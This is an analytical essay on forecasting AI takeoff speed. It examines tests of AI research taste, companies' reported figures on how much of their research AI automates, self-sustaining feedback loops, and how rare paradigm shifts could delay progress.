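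Other tests use citations as a measure of the whole field's opinion. An early one ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared short descriptions of the papers' core ideas, and all three reproduced the ranking about equally badly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste (2026)* trained a model on citation data instead. The trained model kept its advantage in comparisons between papers with similar topics, dates, authors and institutions, so it hadn't simply learned which laboratories are famous, though it could still have learned which ideas are fashionable.

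*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) tests models on decisions that Anthropic's own researchers made. It uses 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the AI's step better than the human's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

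Staff chose these moments because the human had done badly, so the figures overstate the AI's advantage. On 127 other moments where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the AI's step only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's steps more than half the time only if over two-thirds of research decisions were like the detours. Nobody carried out the AI's suggestions, so the test measures the judge's opinion of them rather than their results. Anthropic treats the 64% as an early signal and uses the test mainly to compare models over time.

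A model can score well on an opinion test by sharing people's mistakes, so its score isn't necessarily a lower bound on its taste. If the model agreed with people only when both were right, errors in the human labels would lower its score. For example, if the labels had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and the model's own ρ were 0.6, its correlation with the labels would be about 0.3, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

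If the model's correlation with the labels is 0.31 and the labels' correlation with true quality is 0.5, the model's ρ could in principle lie anywhere between −0.67 and 0.98. Opinion tests can therefore show whether an AI could stand in for a human reviewer, but we can't use them to estimate ρ for a takeoff model without separate evidence that the reviewers are right.

| Test | Scored by | Human accuracy | Best model's accuracy | Best model's ρ from the formula | Likely error in ρ |
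|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Published results | 48.9% | 64.4% | 0.44 | Too low if published ideas are unusually similar |
| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboards | none | 77.1% | 0.75 | Too high; about 0.59 after correction |
| *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* | Results of programs | none | 61.5% | 0.35 | Unclear |
| Bansal and colleagues | Results of programs | none | not used | 0.70, measured directly | Too high, because half the changes aimed to do harm |
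| Foster and colleagues, no pilots | Results of programs | none | 69% | 0.57 | Somewhat too high |
| Baig and colleagues | Ten researchers | 77% | 60% | 0.31 | Could be wrong in either direction |

### What a taste multiplier would need

A taste multiplier compares an AI with a reference researcher, so a forecaster needs ρ for both on the same ideas. Only Wen and colleagues provide both values for real results, and their experts did no better than chance. To turn ρ into a payoff, the forecaster also needs the number of ideas a company can choose from and the spread of their payoffs, and no test measures that spread at a leading AI company.

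Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by measuring how efficiently a model uses compute. Their test comes from P-Zero Research, whose unpublished results had already influenced the August update of the AI Futures Model. In each of eight tasks, the AI designs experiments, a fixed AI coder implements them on one chip, and the AI uses the results to design the next experiment. They paid 24 human experts to do the same job and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. If a model matches the baseline score with half the compute, its multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

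This is much closer to a taste multiplier, but it is measured differently. The baseline is the best of about three experts, whereas a takeoff model usually compares AI with the median researcher. If experts vary as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three is typically about 1.4 times as good as the median, so Opus 5.5 would have about 3.3 times the median expert's taste. On the other hand, a compute multiplier raises research effort by a smaller factor. In the AI Futures Model's throughput formula, with a thousandfold rise in effective coding labour, using compute 2.3 times as well raises research effort only about 1.5-fold.

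The tasks also suit AI better than most research because they are scored clearly and quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted the harder version. Jaffe and Sherburn also searched 540 submissions for ideas with a component that wasn't already in the literature and found none.

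### What a taste slope would need

To estimate the taste slope, a forecaster needs scores on the same test for many generations of models, along with the effective compute of each. Jaffe and Sherburn cover 20 models released since 2023, but their measures of progress give very different slopes.

The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in METR's starting figures, the 3-month doubling time implies about 1.1 taste doublings per doubling of effective compute (*m*), far above the 0.315 needed for a taste-only singularity. If the gain applies only to compute, as in the throughput calculation above, *m* falls to about 0.5, still above the threshold.

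Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of how much compute it used. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, which would give an *m* of about 0.22. This is below the threshold and close to the AI Futures Model's December median of 0.248. Neither measure is exactly the value per experiment that the model needs, so the data don't determine which slope to use.

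They put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model and described the result as a naive extrapolation. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that taste improves as fast per unit of general capability in frontier research as it does on these tasks, although each task uses only one chip. The faster trend is also based on less than a year of data.

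Forecasting ability has improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their main test, given the earlier experiments in the same run. They measured each error relative to how much the scores in that run usually changed. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608, and they estimated that random variation between runs would keep any forecaster's error above about 0.211. The best models have closed about half of this gap. Errors have been falling by about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so we can't tell whether or when models passed human forecasters.

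Forecasting skill depends on access to records of past experiments as well as on effective compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models (2026)* used over 2,600 records of experiments that had taken more than 171,000 chip-hours to run. Giving a model records of past experiments raised the rank correlation between its forecasts and the results by 0.27. Records from three training projects reduced the gap between a model's choices for a fourth project and the best available option by 78%, compared with having no records. In some comparisons, adding records improved the rankings more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

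The AI Futures Model leaves out the effect of experiment records on taste. If that effect is large, a company with a large private archive of experiments could have better AI taste than a rival with equally capable models. A slope estimated by comparing models without such records would miss part of the improvement, as well as the compute the company spent on running those experiments.

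## Predicted speed-ups compared with measured ones

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and these figures can be used to check takeoff models. In most of these models, AI takes over coding well before it chooses experiments better than people do. If that order is right, companies should now see heavy use of AI in coding but only a modest speed-up in research.

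### How modest the speed-up should be

By a rough estimate using the equal-weight version of the throughput formula, experiment throughput would rise about 1.7-fold if AI made coding ten times as fast and nothing else changed. In Kokotajlo's default run, AI has the taste of a median researcher by the time coding is that fast, which multiplies the company's average taste by 1.12. Together, these effects would make software progress about 1.9 times as fast as without AI. If software supplies half of all AI progress and compute keeps growing at its old pace, total progress would speed up about 1.5-fold.

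AI 2027 predicted a noticeable speed-up sooner. Lifland told AXRP that in the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. If research taste is unchanged, the throughput formula gives that speed-up when AI multiplies coding labour by about 5.

### Why 80% of the code can mean a small speed-up

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time, and Claude now writes 80% of it. If checking Claude's code took no time, she would save 32% of her time and work 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times as fast. If checking takes a quarter as long as writing did, she saves 24% and works about 1.3 times as fast. Even with no checking, she could double her speed only if writing code had taken at least 62.5% of her time.

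According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and the company describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

The share of code written by AI could reach 80% without saving anybody any time. If engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds four times as much, Claude's share is 80%. The extra code may be useful, for example as tests or monitoring tools that nobody had time to write, but it is probably less valuable per line.

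### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. This fits the models but tests them only weakly, because a company whose research went 1.5 times as fast would report the same thing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors think this is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

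In an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of such a survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

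In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks. At level 3, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads": it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

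Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

In METR's simple timelines model, research goes about 6% faster if only the 26% counts as automated, and about 58% faster if the whole 90% counts. The 58% figure is too high, since people still direct most of that work closely.

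Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. A model might overrate work by models from its own family, and records that frequently mention Claude may not show who had the idea. Epoch AI calls its ratings on the scale quite subjective and says it isn't clear which tasks AI must take over to start an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI did try to make a separate list of tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. Separate results for those tasks would be far more useful to a takeoff forecaster than the overall 26%.

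### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as an AI that completes clearly specified research tasks for the people directing it, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition does not include choosing the tasks, which is most of what research taste involves.

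By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. But an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

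We can put the companies' figures into the throughput formula as if they measured coding labour. Anthropic also said that each engineer merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

| Figure taken at face value | Rise in coding labour | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up if software is half of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimate for August 2026 | 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.1 |
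| OpenAI's agent time plus human time | 4.1-fold | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's merged lines per engineer | 8-fold | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The dramatic figures fit the models' prediction of a modest speed-up but don't confirm it, because the speed-ups come from the formula and nobody has measured them directly. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures because the hardest tasks to automate become bottlenecks.

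OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads the company's data on real research tasks as flat. The data are hard to interpret, partly because researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, success rates would understate the improvement. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably included much of the open-ended work.

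Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is consistent with people still supplying the research taste. However, a decision takes far fewer words than a program, so planning could matter a great deal and still use little text.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

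Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and compute stopped growing. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

- the rise in research effort from one more index point
- the rise in software efficiency from more research effort, which they put at 1 because both have grown about threefold a year
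- the rise in the index from greater software efficiency, which they put at about 0.065 points for each 1%

Suppose a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%. Software efficiency then rises by about 15%, which adds about one more point, so the loop barely sustains itself. If research effort rises by less than 15%, the gains shrink with each round.

One rough estimate for recent models is a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any gain for engineers. If staff are now 4 times as productive, productivity has grown by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point.

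The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. Using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But the fourfold gain applies to labour, which is only part of the input to research. If labour accounts for a third of that input, the 9% falls to about 3%.

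The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole gain came in the last 8, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect of each point is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call this effect the most uncertain link in the loop and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and his co-authors also describe how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the one whose results are easy to verify. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would only double. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as optimising the code that runs models, and less with designing architectures. This is a version of the taste bottleneck, since judgement matters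 most where checking is hard or resource-intensive.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest rises quickly at first and then slows, so a burst of AI contributions doesn't by itself show that progress will stay fast.

### How AI 2027 has held up, and what forecasters expected

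In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It found that most qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, each year of the scenario would take about a year and a half. The grading covers the period before AI was predicted to speed up research much, so it is only weak evidence about takeoff speed.

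The speed-up is harder to grade. Kokotajlo's August estimate that AI doubled the speed of coding implies a software speed-up of about 1.2, below the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026. Anthropic's count of merged code would put it slightly above the scenario's figure. Which estimate is better depends on how much a line of AI-written code is worth.

In 2025, before most of these reports, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

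A threefold acceleration is hard to reach through coding automation alone. If software is half of progress and compute grows at its usual pace, software progress would have to be 5 times as fast, which is AI 2027's figure for the superhuman coder. The throughput formula reaches 5 only after an 1,800-fold rise in coding labour. A forecaster who trusts the formula should therefore expect a threefold acceleration only if taste also improves or experiments come to need less compute. The forecasters did expect improvements made after the main training run to be the most likely part to speed up, and those usually need less compute.

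METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would show little, because many already expected it to happen by 2027. METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small, some participants seem to have interpreted the definition differently, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

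### Telling a taste bottleneck from a compute bottleneck

If research speeds up only modestly while AI does most of the coding, the cause could be a shortage of good research taste or of chips. Forecasters need to know which, because better AI taste would remove the first limit but could only partly relieve the second.

Cunningham and his co-authors suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. A randomised experiment would be better but expensive, though replacing some of the researchers with AI labour could reduce the cost.

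From today's starting point, the throughput formula predicts that doubling coding labour would raise throughput by 19%, doubling compute by 25%, and doubling both by 49%. After a thousandfold rise in coding labour, doubling it again would raise throughput by only 13%, while doubling compute would raise it by 32%. These differences are small, so errors in the managers' guesses could easily hide them.

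A large benefit from extra compute doesn't show that a company's research taste is adequate, because a company with poor taste can use the compute to test more ideas and keep the best. In the selection model, when payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, testing ten random ideas and adopting the best is worth about 3.4 random picks. Choosing one of 100 ideas with good judgement (a ρ of 0.6) is worth 3.9.

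I would add a test that holds the compute fixed and changes only who chooses the experiments. Other useful signs are whether good ideas are waiting and what extra experiments yield:

| Observation | If taste is the main limit | If compute is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The best researcher ranks a typical team's experiments, with the same compute | Much faster progress | Little change, because the team already chooses well |
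| Ideas that the best researchers rate highly but nobody has tested | Few | Many |
| Share of experiments that lead to an adopted improvement, as companies run more | Falls quickly | Stays about the same |
| What coding agents wait for | Instructions from people | Chips |

There is little public evidence, but some of it is relevant to the table. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown, and the company didn't publish how many of the experiments succeeded.

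OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for safety reasons on August 7, which created a rough natural experiment. In the following week, the compute that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models. They evidently had other experiments ready, which suggests that chips were scarce. But a company short of good ideas would also fill its chips with whatever it had, so the speed of the switch is weak evidence of a chip shortage without some measure of how valuable those experiments were.

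The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, is closer to a test of taste because each experiment needs little compute. Two of its most active contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR also gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the task and a budget of up to $10,000. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so even they would have gained only about 4% with that budget. The contest shows that ideas can limit progress when experiments need little compute, but the most important experiments at a frontier company need a lot of it.

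## If progress needs rare paradigm shifts

The takeoff models described so far assume that more research always produces more progress, so an AI company that doubles its research effort immediately starts improving its software faster. AI might instead advance through occasional new approaches, each followed by years of refinement that yields less and less. A company that had exhausted its current approach could then run thousands of excellent AI researchers and still have to wait for one of them to find the next.

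### Smooth and punctuated progress

Progress is smooth if it consists of many small gains. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls an idea that gives the same result for less compute a "compute multiplier". He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. He guesses that the gains came to about fourfold a year. Eight multipliers of 1.2 would be enough for that, since 1.2⁸ is about 4.3.

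Progress comes in bursts if refinement can improve an approach only up to a limit, and going further takes a new approach. Suppose the current approach could become at most 1,000 times as efficient, and human researchers close half of the remaining distance to that limit, on a logarithmic scale, every two years. Efficiency rises 32-fold in the first two years, 5.6-fold in the next two and 2.4-fold in the two after that. If AI makes research 25 times as fast, it closes half of the distance every month, and efficiency rises about 650-fold in under four months. Progress then almost stops until somebody finds an approach with a higher limit. During those four months, nobody outside the company could distinguish this takeoff from a smooth one.

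The growth law used in most takeoff models describes smooth progress, but it can also describe large shifts if they arrive often enough to average out. If equal gains arrive at random times, averaging eight a year, a typical year's total differs from the average by about 35% (1/√8) and a typical three-year total by about 20%, so a smooth curve is a fair summary. But if one large gain arrives every eight years on average, 69% of three-year periods contain none.

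A takeoff could make progress look smooth even if paradigm shifts are rare. If research went 25 times as fast, each year would hold 25 years of work, and about three shifts would arrive in an average year. This happens only if automated research finds new approaches as readily as it finds small improvements. Forecasters who fit the growth law to past data implicitly assume that it does, because their data include the gains from past shifts. The same assumption is built into Kortum's search model, where large and small gains come from the same random draws.

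### What the history of machine learning supports

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, makes the best argument for smooth progress. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI research is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix that and scale it again. He names the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as examples of the rare insights that made AI much more efficient. In May 2026 he thought AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to, because an uncreative AI could still improve itself, though more slowly than one with novel insights.

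The sizes of the gains partly support him. At fourfold a year, even one of Amodei's tenfold multipliers equals only a year and eight months of ordinary progress. A company that never found one would fall behind but would still make progress.

The evidence for punctuated progress comes from tracing small gains to the ideas they depended on. As described earlier, Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Amodei separates compute multipliers from what he calls shifting the paradigm, when developers change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, by training on increasing amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises producing long chains of reasoning and gets rewarded for correct answers. Because this was new, raising its budget from $0.1 million to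 $1 million produced huge gains. Developers could not have got those gains as cheaply from more pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also shows how much one shift can move a forecast. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo extended METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. A plain exponential put an automated coder in 2034 at the long-run pace, and in 2030 at the faster pace since 2024, when the length doubled about every four months. He thought the most likely reason for the faster pace was that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning. He expected the trend to slow again once reinforcement learning took up most training compute, because companies could no longer scale it so quickly. The project's April 2026 update reported faster progress on METR's tasks, so the slowdown hadn't come by then.

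How often shifts arrive depends on what counts as one. A generous list might be AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017, large-scale pretraining in 2020 and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning in 2024. That is three shifts in the fourteen years after AlexNet, or one every 4.7 years. A stricter list with only the Transformer and reinforcement learning has a gap of seven years. With only three events, the estimated rate is very uncertain. If shifts arrive at random with a constant average rate, the 90% interval runs from one every 1.8 years to one every 17 years.

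People also compile these lists in hindsight, so they leave out approaches that looked like paradigm shifts for a year and then led nowhere. An idea may look like a sharp break only because we have forgotten the earlier work behind it.

### What the takeoff models allow for

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher is a scientific problem that better engineering can't solve. They suggest two ways this could happen. Research might require learning from far fewer examples than coding does, and that ability might come from the architecture and the learning algorithm, so better practice material wouldn't help. Or research might be so much harder to grade than code that developers need new training methods.

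They guess that people would need about five years to solve such a problem without AI help, with an 80% interval of 2 to 15. They expect years rather than decades because researchers have overcome many similar barriers. One example they give is game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to EfficientZero. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and researchers published EfficientZero, which learned video games from about two hours of play, in 2021. The gap was therefore closer to five years than ten, which fits their estimate better.

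The scientific case makes little difference to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. It has the same median and interval as the case in which the new skills just take much more compute to train, and they merge all the cases into a single distribution. Five years of human work take about six months if the speed-up rises gradually from 5 to 25 during the step, but a year if the missing ability arrives all at once, because the speed-up stays at 5 until then.

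They also argue that most barriers to a superhuman researcher would have blocked the superhuman coder too, and they take the coder's arrival as given. A reader who expects the coder to need a paradigm shift should therefore forecast a later arrival for the coder rather than a longer takeoff.

The AI Futures Model has no paradigm shifts. In the December post, Kokotajlo wondered whether to model new paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope", but he didn't build this in. A footnote gives part of the reason a smooth curve might be adequate. If AI will one day make a sudden jump but nobody knows when, the probability that the jump has happened still rises fairly smoothly with time. A smooth curve can then summarize a forecaster's beliefs well, even though no actual history would follow it.

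In August 2026, Lifland described to AXRP a related problem with scenario writing. If a very surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. He was talking about surprising events in general, and thought AI 2027 probably had too few of them.

Of the forecasters, Kokotajlo has said the most about whether a need for paradigm shifts would delay a takeoff. He found two limitations of current AI especially plausible: it doesn't keep learning while in use, as people do, and it needs too much data. He thought researchers might solve either one within a few years, and he doubted that AI had to overcome them before it could automate AI research. A company might make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of thousands of deployed agents and updating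 its model often. Once automation has sped up research dramatically, he expects paradigm shifts to "start to happen soon after", which leaves open how much sooner they would come than without AI.

### A model with random arrivals

Suppose refinement has run out, and human researchers alone would find a new approach once every eight years on average. Suppose also that the chance of finding one is the same every month, however long they have already looked. The median wait is then 5.5 years, close to the five that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose for a scientific obstacle. If AI makes research *m* times as fast and new approaches arrive $m^q$ times as often, then:

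$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{8}{m^{q}} \qquad P(\text{none by year } t) = e^{-m^{q}t/8}$$

The exponent *q* measures how well AI research finds new approaches. Their discovery speeds up as much as everything else if *q* is 1, and not at all if *q* is 0.

AI 2027 gives a speed-up of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. With *q* at 1, the mean wait is then 0.32 years, and the chance of waiting more than a year is about 4%. With *q* at one half, arrivals rise with the square root of the speed-up, so the mean wait is 1.6 years and the chance of waiting more than a year is about 54%. The 25 already includes a discount for duplicated thinking among AI copies, so a *q* below 1 further slows only the arrival of new approaches.

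A smooth forecast treats the eight years as a fixed amount of work. At a speed-up of 25, that work always takes 0.32 years, so the chance that it takes longer than a year is zero.

A company also has to test a new approach at frontier scale before relying on it, for the reasons given earlier about small experiments. Suppose this adds three months, which faster thinking can't shorten. Finally, suppose the company needs three new approaches in a row and can start looking for each one only after it has the previous one.

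| What the company needs | Median wait (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance of more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress, eight years of human work | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0% |
| One shift, *q* = 1 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 4% |
| One shift, *q* = 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 54% |
| One shift and a test, *q* = 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 10% |
| One shift and a test, *q* = 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 63% |
| Smooth progress, 24 years of human work | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0% |
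| Three shifts, *q* = 1 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 40% |
| Three shifts, *q* = 0.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 97% |
| Three shifts and tests, *q* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 96% |
| Three shifts and tests, *q* = 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.3 | over 99% |

If shifts speed up fully, the median wait is a little shorter than in the smooth forecast, because random waits are often short and occasionally long. Tests then matter more than ideas. Testing for three shifts in a row takes nine months if every candidate passes, but more than two years if only one in three passes and the company tests them one after another.

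The table keeps the speed-up at 25 throughout. If each shift also made the AI better at research, the later ones would come sooner. Suppose the speed-up rises from 25 to 79 after the first shift and to 250 after the second, the figure AI 2027 gives for a superintelligent AI researcher. With *q* at one half, the mean wait for all three shifts falls from 4.8 years to 3.0, and more than half of that is the wait for the first. The tests still take nine months.

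A company that needs a paradigm shift to build the superhuman AI researcher has only a superhuman coder, so its speed-up is 5 rather than 25. Its mean wait for the shift is 1.6 years even if shifts speed up as much as everything else. If *q* is one half, the mean wait is 3.6 years, and the chance of waiting more than a year is 76%.

### Whether AI researchers would find new approaches faster

No study has measured *q*. The argument for a low value starts from the claim that AI learns from past work and so proposes ideas similar to that work.

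Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this across 155 areas of science. They gave AI systems sets of five related papers, asked for novel ideas, and collected 219,655 proposals. They then used a language model to represent each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. The AI proposals were on average 0.322 from their starting papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those papers.

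Some of this gap comes from the design. The AI systems had to start from those five papers, while a human author who cites one of them in passing may be writing about something else. Most of the models were also fairly small. But the strongest one, GPT-5.4, stayed closest to its starting papers, at 0.289, so more capable models don't seem to automatically move further from theirs.

Distance is also a poor measure of good ideas, as Tang and Yang's own figures show. One agent system came close to the human distance, at 0.382, when prompted for something unlike anything seen before. But its proposals covered only 25% of the following year's most popular topics, compared with 38% for human papers, the worst result of the five systems relative to humans. Popularity is a doubtful measure too, because a new paradigm usually starts with few followers.

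Other evidence points the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, found no new component in any of the AI submissions they searched. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several systems that write research proposals and finds that those built to carry out whole projects produce the most feasible ideas. One of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ideas. A system that has to complete its project has good reason to choose an idea it can already carry out.

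The best reply is that past work contains many of the ideas behind later shifts. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, about three decades before developers used them in very large language models. Researchers were using attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, by 2014. Reinforcement learning and chains of reasoning both existed before companies combined them at scale. In these cases the hard part was seeing that an old idea deserved a large investment, which takes research taste. An AI with better taste than any human might find the next paradigm in a neglected paper. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* mildly supports this, since its system recombines concepts from earlier papers and scored higher than The AI Scientist for novelty of method.

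The case for a low *q* also rests on similarity among copies. Copies of one model all have the same training, whereas human researchers have different educations. Kanke found that even different models often propose the same experiments. In Tang and Yang's data, AI proposals within a research area were 7.5% closer together than human papers, and proposals from different language models overlapped almost as much as proposals from the same one. A company may therefore gain little variety by running a rival's model alongside its own.

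The 7.5% difference is an average distance, so it doesn't show whether some ideas are missing altogether. Suppose no copy can find one in five of the necessary shifts, however many copies look, and people still find those shifts at the old rate of one in eight years. The other four-fifths arrive 25 times as fast. Compared with a case where copies can find every shift, the median wait rises only from 0.22 years to 0.31, but the 90th percentile rises from 0.74 years to 5.5, and the chance of waiting more than a year rises from 4% to 21%.

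Companies can make AI-generated ideas less similar. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), discussions among AI agents produced more varied ideas when there were more agents, longer exchanges or more varied personas. The study relied only on GPT-4 to judge quality, so it is better evidence about variety than about value. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to propose more original research. Its proposals became more evenly spread over seven broad styles of research, and their coverage score rose from 0.738 to 0.943. Covering more styles is much easier than finding a new paradigm, but the result shows that developers can train a model out of some of its habits.

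On the other hand, collaboration can reduce variety. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes earlier work in which groups of AI agents settled on similar ideas too soon because of how they interacted. It also cites an experiment in which AI help improved individual short stories but made them more alike. Sharing everything it learns would help an AI workforce build up taste, but it might also reduce the variety of its ideas more than collaboration does in human laboratories.

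Researchers disagree on whether a variety of ideas helps. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* cites a finding that agents with more diverse ideas do better on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six research agents on 18 tasks, variety had no clear association with performance, while settling early on one direction did. Both tests reward improvements to an existing program within a fixed task. According to the analysis accompanying *AIM* (2026), a system for managing a pool of research ideas, searching broadly is worth more when good directions are sparse among many plausible ones, which may explain the disagreement. Good directions are common when the goal is to refine a known method and extremely sparse when the goal is to find a new paradigm.

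The remaining argument for a low *q* is that AI would get little feedback on paradigm shifts. Developers train AI on tasks that can be graded quickly and reliably, but it may take years to tell whether a paradigm shift has worked. There are also very few examples to learn from, perhaps four in fourteen years, compared with thousands of small improvements. Companies could make this worse by choosing research agents for their scores on tests like FML-bench. Those scores would favour agents that commit to an approach early, which is a bad habit when looking for a new one.

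Move 37, AI's most famous original idea, surprised expert commentators when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo had excellent feedback, because it had learned from a vast number of games that each had a winner. In May 2026, Clark took it as a weakly bearish sign that nothing more impressive had followed in ten years. He also thought that mathematics and computer science, where AI had made its clearest discoveries, might be unusually suited to AI.

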